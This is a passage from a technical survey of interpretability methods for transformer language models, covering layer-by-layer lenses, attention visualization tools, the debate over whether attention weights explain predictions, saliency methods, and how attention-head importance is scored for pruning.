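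### Tools that follow hidden states through the layers

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a viewer built around a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell shows the most probable decoded word, shaded by its probability. The tool avoids a trained lens so that it works with any supported model straight away. Models such as Llama and Mistral use an input matrix to turn tokens into vectors and a separate output matrix to turn vectors back into tokens. The input matrix decodes early layers better, so InTraVisTo blends the two by depth. In a 32-layer model, the decoder for layer 8 is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix.

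A second view, a Sankey diagram, draws the flow of information between layers as bands whose widths are based on the lengths of the vectors. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 9, attention gets 10% of the flow. Calculating this takes little compute, but length isn't the same as influence, since a short vector in the right direction can change the prediction. Users can also replace part of a hidden state with the vector of another word and let the model continue.

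In their main example, Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to reverse the number 13843234. The model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the last 3. In the grid, they found an "8" in the output of a feed-forward network near layer 29, at the position where the model then wrote "3". They concluded that the model had probably computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward. When they injected an "8" there, the model wrote 432348313, which corrects the order but adds a 3 at the end.

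This explanation is worth investigating, but the evidence for it is weak. Injecting "8" into a layer close to the output would probably produce an "8" even if the explanation were wrong. The flow diagram adds little support, because the block contributed 1.7% where others contributed at least 1.8%, a very small difference. Brunello and colleagues evaluate the tool only with worked examples and report no user study.

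*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) draws the path of each token's hidden state through the layers of models such as GPT-2, with attention overlaid and output probabilities shown alongside. Users can filter out weak influences or compare two alternative outputs to see where they diverge. The abstract reports no evaluation.

The hardest problem for all these displays is that a readable word may play no part in the prediction. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that later layers can overwrite the top word at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) build a test for this into their viewer. Their grid offers the logit lens and the newer Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.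 The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix that describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It isn't fitted to the model's prediction, so it should be less likely to skip intermediate steps, though its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Like the other lenses, it finds only concepts that fit into a single token, a restriction that sparse autoencoder features don't have.

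Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers, questions like the one about Dallas. At the city's own token, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. "Texas" was also readable later, at the last token of the prompt. They then replaced the direction for the original state with the direction for another state. Doing this at the city token made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with at most 8% at the last token. The model therefore worked out the capital only from the city token, although the state was readable at both.

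The Jacobian lens also made the opposite error, failing to show information that was present. In prompts that asked for antonyms, replacing a word's whole hidden state with another word's changed the answer 80% of the time, so the hidden state contained the relevant information. But at the layers where this worked, the lens often showed only formatting symbols. The results come from one fairly small model and a few prompt formats, and Zahedi and colleagues have not yet tested the viewer with outside users.

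## How are attention weights displayed, and do they explain a prediction?

The main displays of attention draw either a head's table of weights, which has one row per token, or the vectors used to compute those weights. They differ mostly in how much of this data they show at once.

### Lines, grids and strips

BertViz prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A line's colour identifies the head, and a heavier line means a higher weight. This makes single links easy to follow. Vig gave GPT-2 two prompts about a doctor who asks a nurse a question, one continuing with "She" and the other with "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggested that the tool could help locate sources of gender bias. However, the lines alone can't show that the model's next words depended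 on that head.

When attention weights are drawn as lines between tokens, the display soon becomes unreadable because the number of lines grows with the square of the text's length. One BERT head needs 100 lines for 10 tokens and 10,000 for 100 tokens, and showing a second head doubles the number. BertViz therefore lets users show only the lines of one token, or only those that run from one sentence to another.

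exBERT draws similar curves, but Hoover and colleagues warn against interpreting attention without looking at the vectors it collects. Their tool can search a corpus for places where a chosen head produced a similar output. They tried this on the word "of" with a head that seemed to do nothing except attend to the next word. It did so in all 50 matches. But the matched words also tended to be prepositions, often followed by a possessive such as "its". The lines would have shown only the position.

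A grid of small heatmaps shows every head at once but leaves out the words. BERT-Large has 384 heads, and users can recognise many of them by the shapes in their heatmaps. A diagonal stripe means that tokens attend to a neighbour, a vertical stripe means that they all attend to the same token, and a cross-hatch pattern often means that the head links two sentences. However, if a heatmap is 60 pixels wide and the text has 500 tokens, each pixel covers about eight tokens, so a single strong link can disappear.

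In T3-Vis, the user chooses a head from a grid, and the tool shades the words of the text to show one row of that head's table of attention weights. Li and colleagues held a focus group of 20 researchers, and most of the praise was for this way of showing attention, especially on long documents. The participants had watched a demonstration but had not used the tool themselves.

The later tool by Li and colleagues, for generative models, shows the row as a strip of shaded tokens that wraps like ordinary text. A strip never gets crowded, but it shows only one row of the table. For a text of 500 tokens, a model with 144 heads has 72,000 possible strips, and users see only the ones they think to open.

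### A map of queries and keys

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows many texts at once by plotting the query and key vectors that produce the attention weights. Each token appears twice on a head's map, once as a query and once as a key, and t-SNE, UMAP or PCA determines where the points go. A set of 200 sentences gives about 10,000 points per head. A query should lie close to the keys it attends to.

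Plotting queries and keys together so that short distances match high dot products requires two adjustments, neither of which changes the attention weights. The first moves all the keys by the same vector v so that the queries and keys overlap. For a given query q, this adds the same amount, q · v, to every score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 might become 7, 6 and 5, but the softmax still gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, which leaves every dot product unchanged. Yeh and colleagues choose c to make distances match dot products as closely as possible. The average rank correlation between distance and dot product was then −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect.

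The maps make different types of attention head easy to spot. In BERT, spirals and small clumps indicated heads that attend by position, for example to the next token. Where queries and keys overlapped closely, tokens attended to themselves and to repetitions of the same word. Yeh and colleagues confirmed these patterns by looking at the attention lines in individual sentences.

The maps are less reliable for individual links. A query and a key from different sentences can lie side by side although no attention can pass between them. Even within a sentence, the weight between a query and a key depends on the competing keys as well as on the distance between the two. The projection adds the distortions described in the previous section. One researcher who tried the tool asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another worried that showing all the heads might be overwhelming. Drawing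 every link on top would clutter the map, so AttentionViz shows only the two highest weights for each token.

None of these displays explains what a query and a key had in common. BertViz comes closest, with a view that multiplies the two vectors number by number. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, go further and look for the directions that carry a particular feature, such as the category of a word. They collect keys that match the query in this feature and keys that don't, keep everything else equal, and compute

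ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

where E is the average over many examples. The main directions of this matrix show where the head encodes the feature. In a small model with two known features, exchanging these parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. Exchanging random directions had much less effect. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, but a researcher has to name the feature in advance, and features that share directions are hard to separate.

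### From a high weight to an important token

Many people look at attention to find out which words a prediction depended on. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues hoped it would reveal "when the model is looking at the wrong thing". *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mainly ones that handle text or text with images. It found that attention was the most common basis for explanations and that evaluation was largely unsystematic.

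Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested mainly BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions) with a single attention layer that combines the hidden states.

The first test compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the prediction. It used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means they agreed on about 68% of pairs, where random rankings would agree on 50%. On posts about hockey and baseball, attention and gradients agreed on only about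 55%. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many unimportant words in a text may lower τ. But a simpler network, which processed each word separately before attention combined them, reached a τ of about 0.65 on the same film reviews. They suspect τ is lower for a BiLSTM because it mixes information from different words. By the time attention is applied, the hidden state at "was" may contain information about the whole review, so a high weight there doesn't mean the word "was" mattered.

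For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and replaced the weights. In one negative review, the original weights concentrated on "waste", but weights that concentrated on "was" gave practically the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found very different weights that gave practically the same prediction for many texts in every data set. The clearest exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. When it detected the disease, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

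In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's first test convincing. They objected to the second because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained part of the model computes the original weights. The model reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

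Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they forced all weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. The news task therefore provides little evidence for or against attention as an explanation. They also retrained the models with different random seeds. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between ordinary runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.

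Next, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights, using the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance. On all four remaining data sets, some imitators had nearly the same F1 score but clearly different weights. So alternative weights do exist, though the text-by-text search exaggerated how different they can be.

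Their last test gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights, so the original weights did contain information about which words are useful. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the imitator's weights did just as well. The diabetes result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the imitator used there had dropped to 0.690.

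"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. Both show that a BiLSTM can make the same prediction with very different attention weights, so the weights don't uniquely explain the prediction. The second paper, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, also shows that the weights aren't arbitrary. It distinguishes a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the model computed. Attention weights may provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful.

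Neither paper tested transformers, where attention weights call for more caution. A transformer mixes words again in every layer, and information can also bypass attention because each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state. The weights also don't account for the value vectors they multiply. In the earlier GPT-2 example, "em" gave 0.67 of its attention to "Data" and 0.24 to "visualization". If their value vectors had lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions would have lengths of 0.067 and 0.48, so "visualization" would contribute about seven times as much as "Data".

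Newer experiments on language models support this caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a model is told not to use a certain word. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

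In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, which increased attention to these tokens by 16–24%. This made no difference to GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, may have harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Adding commas at clause boundaries, however, did improve predictions. They conclude that such tokens contribute through their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they get. However, they verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all heads at once, which could hide the effect of any particular head.

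Attention can still help predict which parts of the input matter if one first checks it against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns from many examples how attention relates to the effect of removing part of the input. Its predictions were competitive with a method that performs removals for every new example and needs much more computation, but they don't account for interactions between tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, with one number for each of a model's 1,152 heads. Its training examples include only correct answers, so it is less clear how well the method works on mistakes, which people debugging a model usually want to understand.

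### Attention that collects on uninformative tokens

Many attention heads give the highest weight to a token with almost no meaning, called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. BERT has similar sinks at its classification token and at the markers that separate sentences. On a heatmap, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe.

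A common explanation is that the softmax forces every row of attention weights to add up to 1, so a head that attends from a noun to its verb must still put its weight somewhere when there is no verb. If most of the weight goes to a token with a very small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role in a decoder because every later token can attend to it and it never takes in information from them.

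A high weight on the first token is not enough to dismiss a head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in deeper layers, removing the heads with the strongest attention to the start of the text had less effect. But according to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a sink adds much the same vector to the output at every token, and this shared signal can matter even if it is small. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists research on both sides.

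Attention sinks can also distort averages. When Dangal and Shakya plotted attention against distance, LLaMA-3.2-1B seemed to attend 3.7 times as strongly to tokens 100 positions away as to tokens 5 positions away. The peak appeared because the first token, which is a sink, happened to be exactly 100 positions away in their sample.

AttentionViz lets users hide the first token and rescales the remaining weights. This can uncover a real pattern or make a faint one look strong. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "nurse" and 0.02 to "doctor", the display changes the last two to 0.80 and 0.20. "Nurse" then seems to dominate, although it received only 8% of the attention, so it helps to check the original weights too.

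### Saliency scores and what they assume

T3-Vis and its successor show saliency scores alongside attention weights. These scores measure a token's influence through the whole model, so they avoid some of the problems above. But they rest on their own assumptions, and the three methods differ mainly in what they hold constant.

Input times gradient, the simpler of the two methods in T3-Vis, holds the other tokens fixed and assumes that the gradient stays the same while the token's vector shrinks to zero. This assumption fails when the output has levelled off. For example, if a model's output equals its single input x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The score is therefore also 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

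Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers while holding the activations from one run fixed. Its conservation rule keeps the total the same in every layer but doesn't guarantee that the score is divided correctly, since dividing it equally among all tokens would also satisfy the rule. The method divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the shares can become absurdly large when the contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 24 and −23.2. Attention layers multiply weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and the propagation rule doesn't determine how to divide relevance between them. Some versions treat the attention weights as constants and therefore ignore how the input produced those weights.

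Integrated gradients, which the later tool uses, compares the input with a baseline x′, often a vector of zeros:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y_c(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The method moves all tokens together in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. In the example of the output that levels off, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. The score is the change in the input times this average, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores of all tokens always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

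The result depends on the baseline, and there is no obvious way to represent the absence of a word. Most points on the path also don't correspond to real text, so the model may behave strangely there. The method is slower too, because it needs a gradient at each of perhaps 50 points.

All three methods give each token a single number, which poorly describes words whose effects depend on each other. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, so it equals 6. Input times gradient gives each input 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 3, even though removing either one would reduce the output to 0.

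One can also combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes an earlier method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients. A high weight then counts only if increasing it slightly would raise the output score. This removes many irrelevant weights, but the gradient still describes only the effect of small changes to a weight.

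### When to read the weights and when to intervene

Attention weights are good evidence of how a head behaves. They show which tokens it drew on, whether it tends to follow position, repeated words or grammar, and whether fine-tuning changed that pattern. Attention Flows compares the patterns before and after fine-tuning. Such findings should hold across many texts and remain visible when attention sinks are excluded.

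Testing whether a prediction causally depended on a token, an attention link or a head requires changing that part and running the model again. One can replace the token, mask the link, as GPT-2 does with later tokens, or remove the head, as T3-Vis allows. Even when a link is masked, the same information may still arrive through another layer or token.

Such tests need a comparison, because almost any change to a text can affect the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) tests its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences from legal cases and checking how the predictions change. If removing these sentences changed the predictions more than removing the same number of other sentences of similar length, that would support the scores. Testing every word or sentence this way is slow, so it makes sense to use attention or saliency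 to choose a few candidates to test.

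## How is the importance of an attention head computed, and when does the score mislead?

The smaller BERT model has 144 attention heads, so users of a tool like T3-Vis need a way to decide which to inspect first. In one case Li and colleagues describe, researchers studying a summarization model looked for patterns in the heads with the highest importance scores. If an important head's score is too low, users can therefore overlook the head or prune it.

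### Removing one head at a time

The most direct measure of a head's importance is the rise in loss when one removes it:

Δₕ = L(without h) − L(with h)

Here L is the average loss over a data set, and removing a head means replacing its output with zeros. If the loss is 0.30 with the head and 0.35 without it, the importance is 0.05. The importance is negative if the model does better without the head.

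In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model and from a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They measured the effect on translation quality and accuracy instead of loss. Removing a head from the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in 4 of those cases the translations improved. At their significance threshold of 1%, about one head in 96 would pass by chance.

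Measuring every head this way takes one run over the data per head, plus one for the intact model. That makes 145 runs for the smaller BERT, which is practical today if the data set is small. Larger models can have a thousand heads or more, and some pruning methods need new scores after every removal, so researchers have looked for estimates that require less computation.

### The gradient on a gate

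Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a number ξₕ, which works as a gate. A value of 1 leaves the head as it is, and 0 removes it. The loss is then a function of the gate, and a Taylor expansion around 1 estimates the effect of closing it:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½ L″(1)

L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ its curvature. If one ignores the curvature, only the slope is left, and a single backward pass gives the slope for all heads at once. The score is

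Iₕ = E |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ| = E |Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|

where E is the average over examples x, and Attₕ(x) is the head's output. The second form is the input-times-gradient method from the previous section, applied to a head's output instead of a token's vector.

Taking the absolute value stops a head's opposite effects on different texts from cancelling. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.4 on one text and lower it by 0.4 on another, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.4. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) gives a related reason: after enough training, the average gradient tends to zero, so a signed average would reveal little about any component.

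However, removing the head in this example wouldn't change the average loss. A high score shows that a head affects the loss on individual texts, but not whether it helps. On a heatmap, a harmful head can have as strong a colour as an essential one.

### The score in T3-Vis

T3-Vis takes its score from Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, who worked on image networks. They define the importance of a weight w as the squared change in loss when w becomes zero, and estimate it as (gw)², where g is the gradient for that weight. For a group of weights they offer two versions:

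(Σ gₛwₛ)²  or  Σ (gₛwₛ)²

The first adds up the products and squares the total, while the second squares each product before adding.

Li and colleagues cite this method, but their appendix describes summing the gradient of the validation loss over all of a head's parameters and doesn't mention multiplying by the weights. Leaving out the weights can greatly change the score. For example, if two weights are 2 and −0.5 and their gradients are 0.1 and 0.4, the plain sum of the gradients is 0.5. The products are 0.2 and −0.2, so Molchanov's first version gives 0 and the second gives 0.08. The plain sum estimates the effect of adding the same small amount to every weight, not the effect of removing the head.

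Li and colleagues may have left the multiplication out of a short description. Their code's documentation doesn't settle this, because it describes the stored numbers only as "relative task importance". *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021), which reuses the score, describes it in much the same way. Anyone comparing T3-Vis scores with those from another tool should first check which formula the scoring script uses.

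Multiplying by the weights still doesn't make the score equal to Michel's. Molchanov and colleagues prove that the squared gradient on a gate equals their first group score for the weights of the layer just before the gate. The equality holds for an attention head's value matrix, because doubling that matrix doubles the head's output, but not for the query and key matrices, because doubling either of them concentrates the head's attention without changing the size of the value vectors. A sum over all of a head's parameters therefore mixes the effect of shrinking the head's output with the effect of spreading its attention more evenly.

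Molchanov and colleagues also found that their first version had a very low correlation with true importance when the group of parameters was too large, again because average gradients approach zero at the end of training. For comparison, a head in the smaller BERT has about 197,000 parameters. Because of the low correlation, Molchanov and colleagues used the second version unless they had gates. Their estimates had rank correlations above 0.93 with measured importance, but those figures are for components of image networks and may not carry over to attention heads.

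### A zero gradient can hide an important head

A small example shows how the gradient can fail. Let the loss be

L = (1 − g)²

with the gate g at 1. The loss is 0 and its slope, −2(1 − g), is also 0, so the head gets an importance score of 0. But closing the gate raises the loss from 0 to 1. The head does all the work, and the score ranks it last.

The curvature would have shown this, because it is 2 everywhere and half of 2 is exactly the rise in loss. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) bases one of its importance measures on this second-order term, on the grounds that the first-order term is close to zero in a trained network. But computing curvature takes a lot of resources. Molchanov and colleagues couldn't do it for their largest experiments because they ran out of memory.

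The score can also mislead when a model is confident and right. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit has a size of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Other things being equal, an example with p = 0.5 therefore counts fifty times as much towards a head's score as one with p = 0.99. A head that many easy, correct predictions depend on can look unimportant as a result. This is a reason to compute scores on held-out data, since a model may fit its training examples almost perfectly.

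Another remedy is to average the slope as the gate goes from 0 to 1, as integrated gradients do for tokens:

∫₀¹ L′(g) dg = L(1) − L(0)

In the example, the slope rises steadily from −2 to 0. Its average is −1, exactly the change in loss when the gate opens.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply this idea to attention weights. If A stands for the weights of all heads in a layer, the attribution for head h is

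Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

F is the model's output, which for scoring heads is the probability of the correct label. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. At α = 0 no token in the layer attends to any other, and at α = 1 the weights have their normal values. Multiplying a head's weights by α also multiplies its output by α, so α scales the output of every head in the layer at once.

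Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, which would give −0.95 instead of −1 in the example above. This took about one second for a 128-token text with the smaller BERT on a GPU of the time.

The result is a table with one number for each pair of tokens. Hao and colleagues score each head by taking the largest number in the table for each text and averaging these maxima over the texts. A head with one link of 0.3 therefore outranks a head with ten links of 0.1 each, although the second head contributes more than three times as much in total.

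The attributions also don't show what happens when one removes a single head. Their sum over all heads in a layer equals the effect of switching off that layer's attention. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that such an exact sum is hard to obtain in standard transformers, because parallel heads and the connections that bypass attention stay active and also affect the output.

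Li and colleagues' later tool for generative models colours attention heads by Hao's score instead of the one in T3-Vis. A strong colour in the later tool means that a head tends to have at least one influential link, whereas in T3-Vis it reflects gradients summed over the head's parameters. Users therefore can't compare colours between the two heatmaps, even though they look alike.

### Two heads that can replace each other

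Even a perfect measurement of single removals can mislead. Let two heads have gates g₁ and g₂, both at 1, and let the loss be

L = (1 − min(1, g₁ + g₂))²

Suppose two attention heads each contribute 1 to a total, and the model needs a total of at least 1 to keep its loss at 0. Closing either head's gate leaves a total of 1, so the loss doesn't change and direct removal gives each head an importance of 0. Closing both gates raises the loss to 1, so pruning both heads at once because of their low scores would ruin the model.

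The gradient is also 0 for both heads. Opening the two gates together, as Hao and colleagues do within a layer, gives each head a contribution of −0.5. These scores correctly show that the pair matters, but a single number per head can't also show that one of the two could be removed without harm.

Rescoring the heads after each removal helps if the score is sound. Once the first head is gone, removing the second raises the loss by 1, which shows that the second head matters. But its gradient is still 0, because the remaining gate sits at the same flat spot as in the first example. A method that rescores with gradients can therefore still remove both heads.

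*Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits the gates of all heads together while keeping the model's own weights frozen. It adds only one adjustable number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. It uses ordinary next-token prediction, so it needs no labels. Fitting the gates jointly takes redundancy into account, but if two heads are interchangeable, the choice of which one ends up open may be arbitrary.

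### What the early pruning experiments found

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by their gradient score and removed them across the whole model, 10% at a time. The translation model lost 20% of its heads and BERT lost 40% before performance dropped noticeably. On SST-2, a data set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, BERT could lose up to 60%. Beyond these points, performance fell sharply. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster.

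They also kept only the best head in one layer and left the other layers intact. For BERT, this made no statistically significant difference in any layer. Pruning across all layers at once did far more damage, so this result doesn't mean that BERT needs only 12 heads, one per layer. In the translation model, one exception was the last layer of attention from the output text to the source text, where keeping only one head lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from about 36.

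Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT on four tasks and used 200 held-out examples to score the heads. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% for their ranking and 40% for Michel's, where guessing among three labels would give about a third. Neither model would be of much use, and overall Hao and colleagues call their method competitive with Michel's, not clearly better. (Their text and the caption of their plot also assign the colours of the curves differently, so the gap deserves a second look.)

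Both groups found that ranking heads by the measured drop in performance worked worse than ranking them by the gradient score, although the gradient score is only meant to approximate that drop. This is probably because they measured performance as accuracy. With 200 examples, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so many heads probably have a measured effect of exactly zero. A gradient can still distinguish between heads whose removal changes no answers. Measuring the loss instead of accuracy would avoid this problem, but not the problem of redundant heads.

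### Attention entropy

A different kind of score ignores the loss and looks only at how a head spreads its attention. The entropy of one row of attention weights a₁, a₂, … is

−Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

The entropy of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier GPT-2 example is 0.83. Equal weights on three tokens would give the maximum of 1.10, and a weight of 1 on a single token would give 0. A head's score is its average entropy over all rows and texts. Pruning methods that use this score usually treat low entropy as a sign of importance, on the theory that a focused head performs a specific function.

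Treating low entropy as a sign of importance can mislead, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink also has very low entropy, even if it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Computing entropy requires no labels or backward pass, but for the same reason it can't show whether the task depends on the information the head collects.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combine entropy with Michel's gradient score. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and compute

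α · importance + (1 − α) · (1 − entropy)

With α = 0.5, a head with a gradient importance of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.55, while a head with an importance of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.9 gets 0.30. Pruning by gradient importance alone would therefore remove the first head before the second, and using the combined score reverses that order.

Choi and colleagues developed this combined score because accuracy often drops abruptly once gradient-based pruning passes a certain point. In a review sentence that a pruned BERT had misclassified, some of the heads lost during the drop had attended strongly to sentiment words, while some surviving heads attended to uninformative tokens. Compared with the gradient score alone, the combined score improved model quality by up to 15.2% and their measure of stability by a factor of 2.04.

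Choi and colleagues argue that the gradient score overlooks attention patterns, since two heads with very different patterns can have similar outputs and therefore similar scores. But if two heads have the same outputs and gradients on a text, removing either one has the same first-order effect on that text, so the difference in their patterns can matter only on other texts. Choi and colleagues give a mathematical bound on how heads behave on other texts, but it doesn't show that low entropy makes any particular head useful.

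The improvement may also come partly from tuning, because α is chosen separately for each task and each amount of pruning. As α approaches 1, the combined score becomes the gradient score, so searching over α gives the combined score an advantage over the gradient score alone. The gain of "up to" 15.2% is the best case, not a typical result.

### Scoring again after every removal

Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, address the fact that a head's importance depends on which other heads remain. Their method scores all heads, removes the lowest, and scores the rest again. The score is a product of three averages:

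Sₕ = E‖G_Q‖ · E‖G_K‖ · E‖G_V‖

G_Q, G_K and G_V are the gradients for the head's query, key and value matrices, and ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient written out as a single vector. If the three averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.02. By default, these are gradients of the length of the model's output vector, not of the loss, so the correct labels don't affect the score.

The table gives their results after pruning. The head counts follow from the number of parameters that each model lost.

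| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of financial texts | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% | 18.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, identifying languages | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% | 7.4% |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 36 of 144 | 84.48% | 77.76% | 5.1% |

With only 27 heads left, about 19% of the total, BERT is still right 90% of the time, but its error rate has tripled from 3.2% to 9.9%. Removing the other heads shrinks the model by less than a quarter, because most of its parameters are outside the attention heads. ALBERT's layers share their weights, so removing one head removes it from all 12 layers.

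Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random pruning, with entropy scores computed once at the start, and with the reverse of both rankings. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, which is good evidence that the score is informative. But they didn't test their own score without rescoring, or Michel's score with or without it, so the experiments can't show how much of the success comes from rescoring.

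The paper also describes the entropy baseline inconsistently. The introduction treats low-entropy heads as important, while the list of baselines calls high-entropy heads the most informative. If the experiments followed the list, the baseline removed focused, low-entropy heads first, and outperforming it would be weak evidence for the paper's method.

The score can also be misleadingly low when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. Small changes to the head's queries and keys then barely alter the weights, so two of the three gradients, and therefore their product, are close to zero even if the head's output is essential. Ranking by entropy instead puts such heads near the top.

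Rescoring is older than Greedy-Gnorm. Hugging Face's *run bertology*, a script partly adapted from Michel's code, masks 10% of the heads at a time by default and recomputes the gradient scores after each round. Removing heads one at a time should be more accurate, but it takes a full round of scoring per head. Gradients also take considerable compute and memory, which *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) names as the main drawback of gradient-based scores.

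### Masking heads in larger models

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure head importance directly in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They mask each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and record the rise in loss on 384 to 768 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

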